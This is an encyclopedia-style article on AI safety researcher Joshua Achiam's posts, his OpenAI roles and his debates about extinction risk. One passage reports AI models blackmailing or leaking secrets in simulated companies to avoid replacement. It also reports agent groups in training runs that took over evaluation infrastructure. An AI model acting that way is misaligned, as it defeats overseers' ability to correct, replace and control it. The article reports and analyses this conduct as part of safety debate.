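# Joshua Achiam on X: posts on AI risk, safety culture and OpenAI, 2021 to 2026

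## Achiam's roles at OpenAI and his view of safety as engineering

Joshua Achiam is an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to July 2026. He led its mission alignment team from September 2024 and spent his last months there as chief futurist. For years he has used his X account, @jachiam0, to argue about how dangerous AI is, what to do about it, and how OpenAI behaves.

Those arguments use some specialized terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, and some of the disputes depend on which one a speaker means. An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses the chance of a good future. "Timelines" are estimates of when AGI will arrive. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend.

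Much of the early concern about AI and extinction developed in two overlapping communities, effective altruism (EA) and rationalism. Rationalism grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Their case relies heavily on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Many versions also involve a hard take-off, a jump from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI within days or weeks, which would leave little time to correct a mistake. Some people persuaded by this case want a pause, a deliberate halt to the development of the most capable systems. Opponents often call them "doomers", usually with some hostility. Accelerationists (e/acc) want AI developed as fast as possible, with little or no restraint for safety's sake.

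Achiam, who belongs to none of these camps, held that AI needed the safety habits that other branches of engineering already had. In a March 2021 post, he called himself "one of the x-risk people" and added that most of them would reject his view on how to prevent the risk. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes that post and several dozen others in *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* (2024), and disputes many of them.

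### From intern to chief futurist

Achiam holds a doctorate in AI from the University of California, Berkeley. He joined OpenAI as an intern in 2017, then became a full-time employee that December and worked on safety research. The Verge's trial post *Achiam started at OpenAI as an intern in the summer of 2017* (2026) dates the start of his internship to the summer, while the Bay City News court report in Wang (2026), *Musk v. Altman live updates*, dates it to September.

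His first prominent title came almost seven years later, on 25 September 2024, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that Achiam would lead a new mission alignment team. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the chief technical officer, Mira Murati, announced her departure the same day.

The team's name, "mission alignment", is OpenAI's term for holding the company to its stated mission, that AGI benefit all of humanity. This is a different job from technical alignment research, which concerns the behaviour of models. Mowshowitz at first mistook Achiam for the head of alignment and had to apologize. According to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*, the team explained the mission and the impact of AI to employees and the public, and tried to keep the company's internal operations consistent with the mission.

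OpenAI disbanded the team early in 2026, after less than a year and a half. Platformer broke the news in February and reported that the company had reassigned seven employees. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, a spokesperson put the number at six or seven and attributed the change to routine reorganization. The spokesperson said the staff were doing similar work in their new posts but could not say where those posts were, which makes the explanation hard to check. Even if it is accurate, seven people who share the job of comparing the company with its mission can object more easily than the same seven spread across other teams.

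Achiam became chief futurist. In a blog post, he described the job as studying how the world will change in response to AI and AGI. He named Jason Pruet, a physicist on OpenAI's technical staff, as a collaborator. It was unclear whether he would have his own team. Three months later, he told a court that he thought about AI's side effects on society, the economy, and national and international security.

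He announced on 7 July 2026 that he would leave at the end of the month. The Chinese business outlet Yicai carried the news on 8 July, Beijing time. 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, reports that Achiam gave no specific reason but said he had considered the decision for a long time and that, because the world now knew what AI could do, he could pursue the mission outside a frontier laboratory too. 吕 also claims, without giving a source, that the February change had put him in a nominal post and removed his power to review new products before launch. A power to hold up launches would not fit well with the other descriptions of his team's work. In August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also listed his departure, alongside those of Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics.

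### Research on limits and hazards

Achiam wrote his best-known paper, *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), at Berkeley with David Held, Aviv Tamar and Pieter Abbeel, before he joined OpenAI. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Usually that one number has to reflect everything the designer wants, including what the program should avoid. The paper uses a second number, the cost, and the goal is to maximize expected reward while keeping expected cost at or below a limit *d*.

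Suppose a warehouse robot has two routes. The fast one earns 10 points and causes 5 bumps into the shelves on average; the slow one earns 6 points and causes 1 bump. The limit *d* is 2 bumps per trip. A robot that always goes fast breaks the limit, and one that always goes slow earns less than it could. The best policy within the limit takes the fast route on a quarter of trips:

- expected cost: 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2 bumps
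- expected reward: 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7 points

A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each bump. That works badly in this example because the robot always goes fast if the penalty is below 1 point and always goes slow if it is above 1 point. The designer knows how many bumps are tolerable but has to guess what penalty to set.

The paper's algorithm changes the robot's behaviour in small steps, with a mathematical guarantee that each step will nearly satisfy the limit. This is important for a robot that learns around people, where mistakes during training matter as much as mistakes afterwards. The guarantee has two gaps that are relevant to Achiam's later arguments. It covers averages, so a robot that stays within 2 expected bumps can still have far more on some occasions. It also covers only the harms that somebody thought to define.

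At OpenAI, Achiam wrote *Spinning Up in Deep RL* (2018), a free course in reinforcement learning with neural networks. The course includes an introduction to the theory, a reading list, exercises, and short documented programs for the main algorithms. In November 2022 he also posted a thread of links to AI safety papers and courses, most of them practical.

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022) is closest to the subject of his posts. Heidy Khlaaf was the first author, and Achiam was one of four co-authors. They studied Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model, and set out a procedure for finding the technical, social, political and economic hazards of releasing such a system. They also proposed a way to measure how complicated a written request the model could turn into working code, compared with a human programmer. This measurement is relevant to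 the hazard analysis because the harm a code-writing model can do depends on how well it writes code.

### The 2018 exchange with Elon Musk

Achiam made a safety argument in person long before he had a large audience. The episode became public through *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder of OpenAI, accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying its origins as a charity. Achiam testified on 13 May 2026, the last day of evidence.

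The meeting Achiam described took place in February 2018, about two months after he became a full-time employee. Musk was leaving OpenAI's board and explained why to nearly the whole staff, some 50 or 60 people. In Achiam's account, reported by Wang, Musk said that Tesla would speed up its AI work and compete for the same engineers. He also said he was unhappy with OpenAI's progress against Google's DeepMind and wanted to move faster on his own. Several of the safety staff asked what would happen if he started a race.

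Achiam joined in and told Musk that racing to AGI was an "unsafe proposition". His reasoning, which KTVU's *Live updates* quote at length, was that nobody at the time knew which technical path would lead to AGI, or whether a system left running overnight might be able to break encryption and take over the world by morning, the most extreme form of a hard take-off. He argued that people who could not rule this out should not hurry, though he did not predict in 2018 that it would happen.

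Achiam said Musk grew defensive and called him a jackass. At the next staff meeting, Achiam's colleagues gave him a small trophy with a golden jackass on it, inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety."

In his own testimony, Musk denied calling anyone a jackass but allowed that he might have said something friendly like "don't be a jackass", as Elizabeth Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom for The Verge. Achiam had reasons to favour OpenAI's side. He went on to praise the company's leaders and its commitment to safety, and under cross-examination he agreed that he held a large stake in it, worth more than $10 million according to one court report and more than $50 million according to KTVU. His account of the insult is still more believable than Musk's, because he named Dario Amodei as the man who handed him the trophy, and Amodei now runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic and would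 have little reason to back up an invented story. But OpenAI's lawyers did not put the trophy into evidence, and the verdict does not settle what Musk said, because the jury found on 18 May that he had sued too late.

### Hazard lists and specifications

Many of Achiam's posts survive only as copies or quotations, often without the surrounding replies. People who quote him tend to pick posts they want to argue with, so the record supports conclusions about particular posts and dates but not about the account as a whole.

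The posts on engineering date from 14 March 2021, when Achiam was a researcher with no leadership title. He wrote that "we'll get there" if the field adopts the safety practices common in other engineering professions. He said that "surfacing and prioritizing hazards, and making that analysis legible" in particular had to become normal.

In a chemical plant or an aircraft programme, this is a routine with fairly fixed steps. Engineers list the ways the system could hurt someone, rate each hazard by severity and likelihood, deal with the worst ones first, and record what they did about each. The record is "legible" if a regulator or an engineer from another firm can read it and find what it missed. A laboratory that only says it takes safety seriously gives outsiders nothing to check. Achiam thought the people most worried about AI had discarded these established methods, and he called this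 "one of the dumbest mistakes" that a group of otherwise very smart people had ever made.

Engineers also need a statement of what a system is supposed to do, since without one they cannot say that it has failed. On 31 December 2022 Achiam posted a made-up quotation saying that the most important thing everyone could possibly do was to sit down and "actually write a damn specification". He attributed it to "almost no one in the field of AGI alignment". On 10 December 2023 he wrote that alignment researchers were now talking about building the specification and that he was "bullish on this". He cited a short talk by the physicist Max Tegmark and the research agenda of David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, who wants AI systems to come with mathematical proof that they meet a formal specification.

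Achiam described the kind of specification he had in mind in a thread of 28 April 2023. He argued that businesses want to hand decisions to AI with little or no human oversight, so an AI "won't have to take what it is given freely", whereas much safety thinking assumes that it would take power by stealth or force. Any plan that depended on AI never getting power had therefore already failed, in his view. He wanted researchers to go through the decisions that AI would actually make, one domain at a time, and work out, for example, how to stop it from making financial choices that risk a wipeout, or how much computing power it may assign to its own retraining. For each domain, they would collect data, model the process, and turn limits on outcomes into training objectives. He thought general questions, such as how to detect power-seeking, were useless by comparison. This approach applies the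 logic of his 2017 paper to a whole economy, with separate constraints for every kind of decision.

Mowshowitz partly agrees. He considers ordinary safety practices necessary and better than what AI companies do now, and he says some major laboratories fall well short of them. He thought someone at OpenAI who believed in them strongly was doing a lot of good there. But he does not think they are sufficient, because the threats from AI are too broad and too unlike those in other industries. He expects the usual methods to succeed on their own only if they lead people to realize that they must stop.

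His best argument for this is in another passage, on estimating risk, where he says that considering dangerous scenarios one at a time treats everything nobody has imagined as safe. A hazard list has the same weakness. Aviation and chemical engineering have partly overcome it by learning from accidents, which revealed hazards that no committee had foreseen. The same approach works for AI failures that people survive and can study, but not for one that causes extinction, which is the case where Achiam's "we'll get there" most needs support. His narrower claim, that developers should publish hazard analyses that others can check, is sound in both cases.

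The two men also disagree about what a specification should contain. In July 2023 Achiam complained that alignment researchers seldom engage with the range of human values they hope to give to AI, and often seem not to know whether they are trying to protect the human body, present-day politics or the freedom to change both. He called it a "cop out" to answer that the first task is to keep everyone alive. Mowshowitz replies that Yudkowsky and others have treated the question as central for well over a decade, and that its difficulty is a reason not to fix an answer now, because a well-meant but slightly wrong statement of human values, once locked in, could destroy most of what people care about. He would rather keep humans alive and in control so that they can choose later.

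Achiam's plan for separate domains avoids some of that danger, because a limit on trading losses does not require a theory of the good life. But the plan is hard to reconcile with his own premise, stated in April 2023, that the market is eager to hand over authority. Mowshowitz points out that customers want general agents that will take a vague instruction and look after their affairs, not narrow systems with well-defined jobs. If the market is as eager as Achiam said, much of that authority will go to systems whose tasks nobody has written down.

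## The November 2022 thread on the probability of extinction

On 12 November 2022, in a thread of 28 numbered posts, Achiam described how likely he thought catastrophe was. He was then a researcher at OpenAI with no leadership title, and the company had not yet released ChatGPT. He expected AGI within two decades, with "things getting weird soon", and thought existential risk was real. But he thought people greatly exaggerated the chance that an AGI would kill everyone as a means to some other goal.

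Achiam wrote the thread mostly in response to the offence caused by an earlier post, in which he had suggested that some claims about AI safety had a psychological root. Six of the posts therefore deal with his standing to make such criticisms. He had published research on AI safety and had friends among rationalists and effective altruists. Years earlier, he had attended the wrap party for *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's book-length fan fiction. He called himself an "overly charitable half-insider" who had mostly kept his complaints private.

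### Why he expected AGI soon but not extinction

Achiam compared AI progress to pouring cement and said the field was about a decade in, with another decade to go, which points to the early 2030s. He expected models to get about ten times better at general tasks every two years, which compounds to a factor of 100,000 over a decade. He did not say how he would measure this, and he thought it unclear where the gains on specific tasks would run out.

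Anyone who expects that much progress needs a reason not to expect disaster soon afterwards. Achiam's most concrete reason was that bottlenecks would keep AI from superintelligent performance in many domains. He thought they might not last even a few decades, but that they ruled out superintelligence "in the first week of a bootstrapping event", when an AI starts to improve itself. This is a much stronger argument against a hard take-off than against a slower one. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, also rejects parts of Yudkowsky's case. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he expects AI to go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition in years, possibly months. A few months would give people time to notice a problem, but perhaps not enough to agree on a response.

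Achiam also had a "gut feeling" that safety researchers overestimate how much the far future depends on small changes made now. He linked to an essay on his personal site, Just Josh. *Two Opposing Views on AGI Safety* compares two pictures of AGI's impact. The first draws on chaos theory, where a tiny disturbance can change everything that follows, so a few decisions made now could save or doom all future life. The second draws on statistical mechanics, the physics of very large numbers of particles, where individual disturbances average out and the whole behaves predictably. In this picture, many AI systems develop gradually and the worst outcomes are improbable. Achiam described his own view as roughly 10% chaos and 90% statistical mechanics. He added that people could still make serious mistakes and lose much of what humanity might have achieved.

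Achiam's main argument in the thread was against the idea that murder would be useful to an AGI. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a careful version of the argument Achiam was resisting, that agents much more intelligent than people would plausibly have instrumental incentives to seek power over humans if they had problematic objectives. Achiam accepted that an AGI might want to control its surroundings and avoid shutdown, but he thought it could do this more easily by making people too happy to want to turn it off. He again appealed to physics, where natural processes tend to settle into low-energy states, and said that one should expect "lotus-eater instrumentality" rather than "ultramurder instrumentality".

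This is a fair reply to anyone who jumps from "wants to avoid shutdown" to "kills everyone". An AI that depends on people to run its power stations has good reason to keep them content. That reason weakens once machines can do the work, because contented people still use resources and might change their minds or build a rival. The argument from physics depends on pleasing people being the low-energy option, which is the point in dispute. Carlsmith's argument also concerns power over humans, which an AI could hold even if the population were happy. By the usual definition of existential risk, permanently losing control of humanity's future in this way would be a catastrophe even if nobody were killed. Two posts later, Achiam partly conceded this when he complained that researchers treat x-risk as a binary and overlook paths that one person would call a catastrophe and another "a glorious utopia".

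Achiam thought the field underrated accidents. An aligned and helpful AGI might help people do something very dangerous because they asked for it and nobody knew the danger. He answered the objection that such an AGI would warn them by saying that it cannot notice a danger if the relevant information is split up and kept from it. In a later clarification, he gave the example of a scientific problem whose solution lets people build a superweapon. He also worried that AI would come to run many things in ways nobody could explain, so that many of them might fail together.

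In the thread, Achiam said he expected pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of mostly human text, to bias AGI towards human values, but he gave no argument for this. He also left out deception, though he admitted that he probably owed readers a blog post on it. This omission is serious because an AI that only pretended to be friendly would look exactly like the cooperative one he predicted until it no longer needed people.

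### Anxiety and social pressure

Achiam rejected the broadest reading of the post that had started the row, saying he did not think worry about AGI or x-risk was specifically a product of anxiety disorders. But he thought very high estimates of x-risk within ten years came partly from a culture of "wild speculation shaped by anxiety". In his view, members of that culture punished disagreement socially, treating people who gave low estimates as not sufficiently on side and people who called the high estimates crazy as refusing to engage.

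He argued that bad estimates could persist because the people best able to rebut claims of near-certain doom lack the time or standing to write the long, jargon-heavy essays the community expects. The high estimates then go unchallenged, and events cannot refute them for another decade or so. Outsiders see the uncorrected claims and discount everyone who works on AI safety, which makes the real risks harder to address. In a postscript, he urged the community to take more seriously the researchers who study AI's fairness and social effects, because so many of the risks involve an AI persuading a person of something.

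The mechanism Achiam described is plausible, but it shows only how an estimate could be too high without anyone correcting it. Staff at AI companies also face pressures that push estimates down. The response to the thread was milder than his description suggests. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who works on existential safety, wrote the next day that it made "a lot of good points" that many people in the field underappreciated, and that he had several significant disagreements (Krueger, 2022). This was only one person's response, though, and the pressure Achiam described would most affect people less established than either of them.

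### Three events and three estimates

Achiam's three figures are easy to confuse because they refer to different events. Two come from the later clarification, which *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* reproduces. The third comes from a thread of criticism and advice for effective altruists.

| Event | Achiam's estimate |
|---|---|
| Everyone is dead within 10 years | one in a million ("1e-6") |
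| Everyone is dead within 100 years | "much less than 100%" |
| AGI immediately and intentionally kills everyone | anyone who says 5–10% or more is "absolutely not thinking clearly" |

The first two cover death from any cause by a certain date, while the last covers only one cause and has no date. A person could be sure that AGI will not arrive before 2040 but think it has a 10% chance of killing everyone when it does. That person can agree with Achiam about the next ten years and still, by his account, not be thinking clearly.

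None of the three covers a world in which people survive but permanently lose control. The forecasting group Samotsvety did include such outcomes. Samotsvety's members put the chance of an existential catastrophe through misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, the newsletter Future Matters reported in 2022. That is 250,000 times Achiam's ten-year figure, but the ratio greatly overstates how far apart they were because Samotsvety's estimate covers a broader kind of disaster and a period almost eight times as long. Christiano's *My views on “doom”*, as copied on Longterm Wiki, also distinguishes between dying from AI directly and dying from something else that AI has sped up. Achiam's superweapon would belong in the second category.

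The original number is also in some doubt. A reader commenting under *AI 83 The Mask Comes Off*, a 2024 issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter, quoted Achiam's 2022 post as giving misaligned AGI doom by 2032 a probability of "<1e-6%". With the percent sign, that is less than one in a hundred million. Achiam gave the figure as one in a million when he explained himself, so it is fairer to hold him to that.

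It is still very hard to defend. Mowshowitz concedes that the narrow wording makes it "less crazy", since it leaves out worlds where people are alive in 2032 but already doomed. He does not see, though, how anyone could have so little doubt about their own model of the situation. The arithmetic is short. Let *e* be the chance that Achiam's whole picture of AI is wrong, and *r* the chance that everyone is dead within ten years if it is. The total risk must be at least *e* × *r*. If both are 1%:

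0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000

That is a hundred times his figure, before adding any risk from the case where he is right. Achiam could answer that *r* should be much smaller than 1%, because killing every human within a decade is difficult even for a hostile superintelligence. But with *e* still at 1%, his figure requires *r* to be no more than one in 10,000, and he gave no argument for a number that low. His own essay also makes his figure harder to defend if his 10% for the chaotic picture is a probability and not just a way of describing his leanings.

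His timeline causes another problem, because he put AGI about a decade away and so could not assume it would arrive after the ten years were up. If he gave AGI at least a one-in-five chance of arriving within that period, his figure would imply that, if it did arrive, the chance of everyone dying before the period ended was at most one in 200,000.

None of this shows that the people Achiam was criticizing were right, since one in 10,000 is still 500 times smaller than 5%. He could be right that extinction within ten years was very unlikely but wrong by a factor of a hundred or more about how unlikely. The model-error argument does undermine his claim that nobody thinking clearly could put the chance of being killed by AGI, at any date, as high as 5%. Mowshowitz calls that remark dismissive and overconfident, partly because the people Achiam was judging might not have meant the same thing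 by AGI.

Mowshowitz had himself misread Achiam by then. In early October 2024, about a week after Altman announced the mission alignment job, he quoted some of the old posts in *AI 84 Better Than a Podcast* and concluded that Achiam had been lecturing effective altruists that misalignment risk from AGI was not real. He had tried and failed to reach Achiam for comment, and he had not searched for other posts. A week later he apologized and published the longer analysis, in which he wrote that Achiam clearly believes the risk is real and has worked to reduce it. Achiam looked at a draft to confirm that it had no major errors, which makes the analysis a good guide to his posts but does not mean he accepted Mowshowitz's objections.

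### Do most goals lead to power-seeking?

On 9 March 2023 Achiam returned to instrumental convergence, the assumption behind the murder scenario. He pointed out that every goal of the form "cause X" has a longer counterpart of the form "cause X by means of this exact series of actions".

A robot whose goal is a cup of tea on the table will do better with money for tea, a spare kettle and nobody to switch it off. If its goal is instead to put tea on the table through one fixed sequence of movements, money and a disabled off switch are no use to it, because getting them is not in the sequence. Any ordinary goal has a vast number of these inert versions. Achiam asked whether most possible goals are inert or most produce drives for power. If the dangerous goals had "measure zero", meaning that a randomly chosen goal had zero probability of being dangerous, then a slightly misaligned AI would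 almost surely be harmless. He said that nobody knew whether this was so, and that people worried about x-risk treated the answer as a "shibboleth" that needed no proof.

Mowshowitz grants that one can always remove the drives by adding enough constraints to a goal, but he finds it absurd to think that people would plausibly give an AI goals like that. People spend most of their lives on things they want only as a means to something else, and he expects the same of any system with a large goal. He thinks it possible that highly capable AIs will mostly lack such drives, but he would be astonished if they did.

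Carlsmith has the stronger argument, because developers do not choose goals at random. A goal that lists every movement is useful only to someone who has already worked out the movements, and customers pay for AI to do that part. Training therefore favours systems that find their own methods, which are the ones that can discover uses for money, access and staying switched on. Achiam was right that a claim of inevitability needed evidence, but Carlsmith had claimed only that the incentives were plausible.

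Some later evidence comes from 2025, when Anthropic tested models from several developers as agents in simulated companies. Some models from every developer resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. The tests left the models few other options, so the results are a better guide to what models can do under pressure than to how often they would do it.

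An incident at OpenAI in 2026 is harder to attribute to an artificial test. The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights* summarizes an account by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel of three successive "agent civilizations" that emerged inside OpenAI's training runs over three months. Each was wiped, and the second and third formed from traces of the one before. The third took over infrastructure that OpenAI used for evaluation. The outside investigators saw only about a thousand of many thousands of transcripts, from a seven-day window. Another episode, *Pick Your Poison*, treats it as clear by mid-2026 that the safety community had been right to worry about AIs taking extreme actions in pursuit of arbitrary goals. The tests and the incident show that the goals AI systems acquire in practice can produce such drives, which is what matters for safety, though they don't measure what share of all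 possible goals is dangerous. Killing everyone would take much more than such drives, and Achiam's doubts about that step still stand.

### Power given freely

Achiam's thread of 28 April 2023, on businesses that hand power to AI freely, also led him to a conclusion about x-risk.

Achiam was commenting on a post by Joshua Browder, the founder of the consumer service DoNotPay, who had given an agent built on GPT-4 access to his bank account, financial statements, credit report and email. Browder reported that he was $217.85 better off so far. Achiam thought this illustrated why he rated x-risk from competition for resources as low: "There just isn't a competition." He saw people and AI as set up for "enthusiastic collaboration", but still considered accidents and human malice plausible routes to extinction.

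Mowshowitz replies that Browder's experiment is how the competition would begin. Browder tells his agent to make money, and everyone else tells theirs to do the same. Anyone who keeps a person in charge of a task that AI does better falls behind, so people hand over more authority than they would if they could all agree to hold back. The agents then compete on behalf of their owners. Mowshowitz asks how it would differ from taking control to pursue a joint objective if the agents all cooperated instead.

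Achiam's point makes a violent seizure of power less likely, because an AI that already manages the money has less reason to steal it and no reason to start a war for it. But people who give an AI power freely may later want it back, and a conflict could begin then. A badly aligned AI would be more dangerous in that conflict, because it would already have the money and access that it lacked in the older scenarios. It would not need a hard take-off to get them, so the bottlenecks that Achiam relied on in November 2022 would offer less protection.

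### AGI in 2022 and in 2026

Achiam's estimate of when AGI would arrive has changed a lot. On the day of the 2022 thread, he also wrote that the timelines and probabilities he was criticizing were "way, way out of connection to reality". Two years later, Mowshowitz noted that many people at OpenAI, including Altman, had since given such timelines.

By December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model, Achiam was leading mission alignment and sounded more urgent. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's o3 Sparks AGI Debate* describes a passionate thread he wrote about how unprepared the world was.

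As chief futurist, Achiam gave an online talk, which OpenAI (2026) posted on 26 February. He said AI was "pretty close by most subjective measures" to what people would once have considered AGI. He used the definition in OpenAI's charter, a system that can do most of the economically valuable work people do. He listed three things that critics say are missing. AI still did worse than people on a long tail of tasks, could not yet learn continually from a few experiences, and could work alone only for a limited time. The evaluation group METR had found that the best models succeeded about half the time on tasks of roughly five to ten hours, and that this length was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would reach about 50 to 110 hours in two more years. Achiam expected that within a couple of years people would look back and say they had crossed the threshold, though they might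 struggle to say when.

He went further in *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (2026), an interview with Theo Jaffee that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) posted on 4 August, a few days after his announced departure date. According to its summary, he thinks society may already have entered an AGI era without fully recognizing it, and the biggest changes may arrive gradually. According to Buteau's *Lessons from Joshua Achiam*, he also argued that people quickly get used to abilities that would have amazed them a few years earlier. He speculated that physics might limit machine intelligence, because a given amount of energy and space allows only so much computation, but he could not say how far away that limit was.

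If AGI had arrived by the summer of 2026, it came less than four years after Achiam said the field had another decade to go. That is within his outer limit of two decades, but the people whose short timelines he had mocked were closer. He was more accurate about how it would arrive. He had predicted that AI would not leap to superintelligence in a week, and by 2026 he was describing a threshold that people might cross without noticing. AGI's early arrival would not show that the others' estimates of extinction were right, but it would make his own harder to defend. He had put the probability at one in a million for the ten years to 2032, and by his account AGI may be present for more than half of that period.

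## Disputes over a shutdown, optimism and a pause, 2023 to 2026

On 29 March 2023 Achiam, still a researcher without a leadership title, accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence. TIME magazine had just published Yudkowsky's essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), a response to an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Yudkowsky thought six months was far too short. He estimated that learning to make superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years, and he thought everyone would die if the first attempt failed.

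### Is an enforceable ban a call for violence?

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Governments would shut down the large clusters of graphics chips (GPUs) that companies use to train AI, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as methods improved. Achiam objected to how Yudkowsky proposed to enforce the halt. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, Yudkowsky wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary.

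Achiam wrote that Yudkowsky "is going to get AI researchers murdered at some point", in a post that *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* reproduces. He called the airstrike passage a direct call for violence and said that such calls had no place in AI safety. He also said that Yudkowsky did not work in alignment and so had not founded the field, and that almost all of Yudkowsky's technical predictions over twenty years had been wrong. The post gave no examples. Mowshowitz asked two AI models about Yudkowsky's predictions, and both answers leaned towards "mostly true". That is weak evidence too, because a chatbot's overall verdict depends heavily on which predictions it picks.

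Richard Ngo, who then worked on AI governance at OpenAI, told his colleague Achiam that he had misunderstood how policy discussions work. Ngo argued that, by Achiam's standard, everyone who wants the police to arrest lawbreakers is in favour of violence, yet nobody treats support for a law as support for violence. He said the same was true of international treaties. He also thought Achiam was spreading the idea that Achiam himself feared, that people worried about AI condone attacks on researchers, and asked him to stop.

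Achiam did not accept that he had misunderstood. He replied that Yudkowsky's message was that the people building AI are going to kill everyone's children, and that violence is acceptable and even necessary to stop them. The part about children is fair, since Yudkowsky had written that everyone would die, "including children who did not choose this". The part about violence leaves out who would use it. Yudkowsky proposed that governments destroy a building, not that private citizens attack anyone.

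Ngo's comparison with the police is sound, but a law binds everyone in a country, whereas a treaty normally binds only the states that sign it. Mowshowitz, who sides with Ngo, describes the plan as using force as a last resort to uphold an international agreement, and says every treaty works that way. His description covers a country that signs the ban and then cheats, but Yudkowsky's airstrike passage was about a country that had never signed.

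Yudkowsky conceded the difference in follow-up posts, collected in *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism* (2023), agreeing that most treaties bind only their signatories and that a threat to strike a country outside one would be "extraordinary". He offered as a precedent Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. A commenter under the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* thought Israel had been right to bomb it, but pointed out that the raid broke international law and that no treaty had authorized it. The UN Security Council could make such a strike lawful by authorizing it, but any of its five permanent members could veto the authorization.

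Ngo was right that Yudkowsky had not incited anyone to murder, and Achiam was right that the plan included acts of war. Yudkowsky wrote in the same posts that an effective treaty might mean sanctions that starve families or a war that kills people outright. He said he had stated this openly so that critics could argue that the ban was not worth it. Achiam's post did not make that argument. He could easily have done so, because he estimated the chance of extinction within ten years at one in a million, and almost nobody would risk a nuclear war to remove a danger that small.

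### Yudkowsky's case against unlawful violence

By 2026 there was some evidence on Achiam's prediction that somebody would get hurt, which is a separate matter from what Yudkowsky had proposed. An attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. A commenter under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* quoted the criminal complaint, in which the suspect said he had to "lead by example" if he was going to urge others to kill. Another commenter had heard that at least two activist groups, Stop AI and Pause AI, had already rejected him because of his interest in violence.

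Yudkowsky published the essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, on 13 April 2026. He still wanted a worldwide ban, now with all specialized AI chips kept in a limited number of datacentres under international supervision. He also still accepted that countries might have to bomb a datacentre if diplomacy failed, but he said much more about why individuals should not take matters into their own hands.

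In 2023 Yudkowsky had relied on the difference between lawful and unlawful force, and he now explained why it matters. Under a working legal system, he argued, force comes from a few sources with rules that people can learn, so they can avoid it. Someone who pays their taxes does not get shot. This account fits a strike on a non-signatory better than the word "lawful" does, because the allies could announce the rule years in advance. His example was North Korea, which would know that it could keep its other buildings intact by shutting down one datacentre. But predictability is a low bar, since an extortionist who always carries out his threats is predictable too. One commenter objected that Yudkowsky had not shown that states are the actors whose force is predictable, because many punish people capriciously.

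Yudkowsky's practical argument is more persuasive. A ban works only if it covers the whole world, because a superintelligence built in Iceland would kill people everywhere else. Stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people. If an attack removed one executive or ruined one company, competitors would buy the spare chips and hire the staff, and other researchers would make the missing discoveries a few months later. Yudkowsky added that movements which renounce violence succeed more often, but the evidence for that is weaker than he implied. A commenter who had reviewed the research cited a 2021 meta-analysis of experiments on news stories about protests. Reading about nonviolent protest made people more favourable to the cause, while reading about violent protest had no clear effect.

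The argument that violence would be futile does not address what a person should do if it would work. When people raised this on Twitter, Yudkowsky pointed to an older essay in which he had argued that good ends do not justify such means among humans.

The attack on Altman's house makes Achiam's fear look reasonable, but it does not show that the airstrike passage was to blame. Anyone who expects AI companies to kill everyone already has a motive for violence, with or without a treaty. To remove that motive, Yudkowsky would have to stop telling people how dangerous he thinks AI is. He replies that a belief is not false just because somebody could use it to argue for violence.

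### What alignment is supposed to protect

In July 2023, Achiam complained that alignment researchers neglect the human values they hope to give to AI. His complaint was partly about how those researchers live. He thought many of them led "highly out-of-distribution lives" (in machine learning, "out-of-distribution" describes cases unlike those a system has learned from) and that their ideals rejected much of what human values have to offer. He said he meant this with love, and that alignment was an important field and the existential risk from AGI was "nonnegligible".

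People's opinions depend heavily on how they arrive at them, so an AI that talks to everyone every day could change what humanity wants without forcing anybody. Achiam also asked whether researchers who feared this had any theory of which kinds of influence are legitimate.

Mowshowitz answers that people must first stay alive and keep the ability to choose. He argues that developers can find out whether they are able to make an AI reflect the values they pick before they know which values are right. If they succeed, they can use the AI to help them work out what they value. He mentions Yudkowsky's proposal of "coherent extrapolated volition", under which an AI would aim at what people would collectively choose if they had accurate information and enough time and skill to think it over. Mowshowitz would accept that outcome, though he is not confident it would preserve much of what he cares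 about. He worries more about whether any humans get to choose than about which ones do. He also expects an attempt to settle the question today to become a political fight.

This is a good reason to postpone the choice of values, but it does not answer Achiam's question about influence. If people work out their values with an AI's help, the AI could easily steer them. Nobody could tell whether humanity had chosen its values freely or been talked into them without first working out what counts as a free choice, so Mowshowitz's plan needs that part of the theory before the rest.

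### LeCun and the optimists

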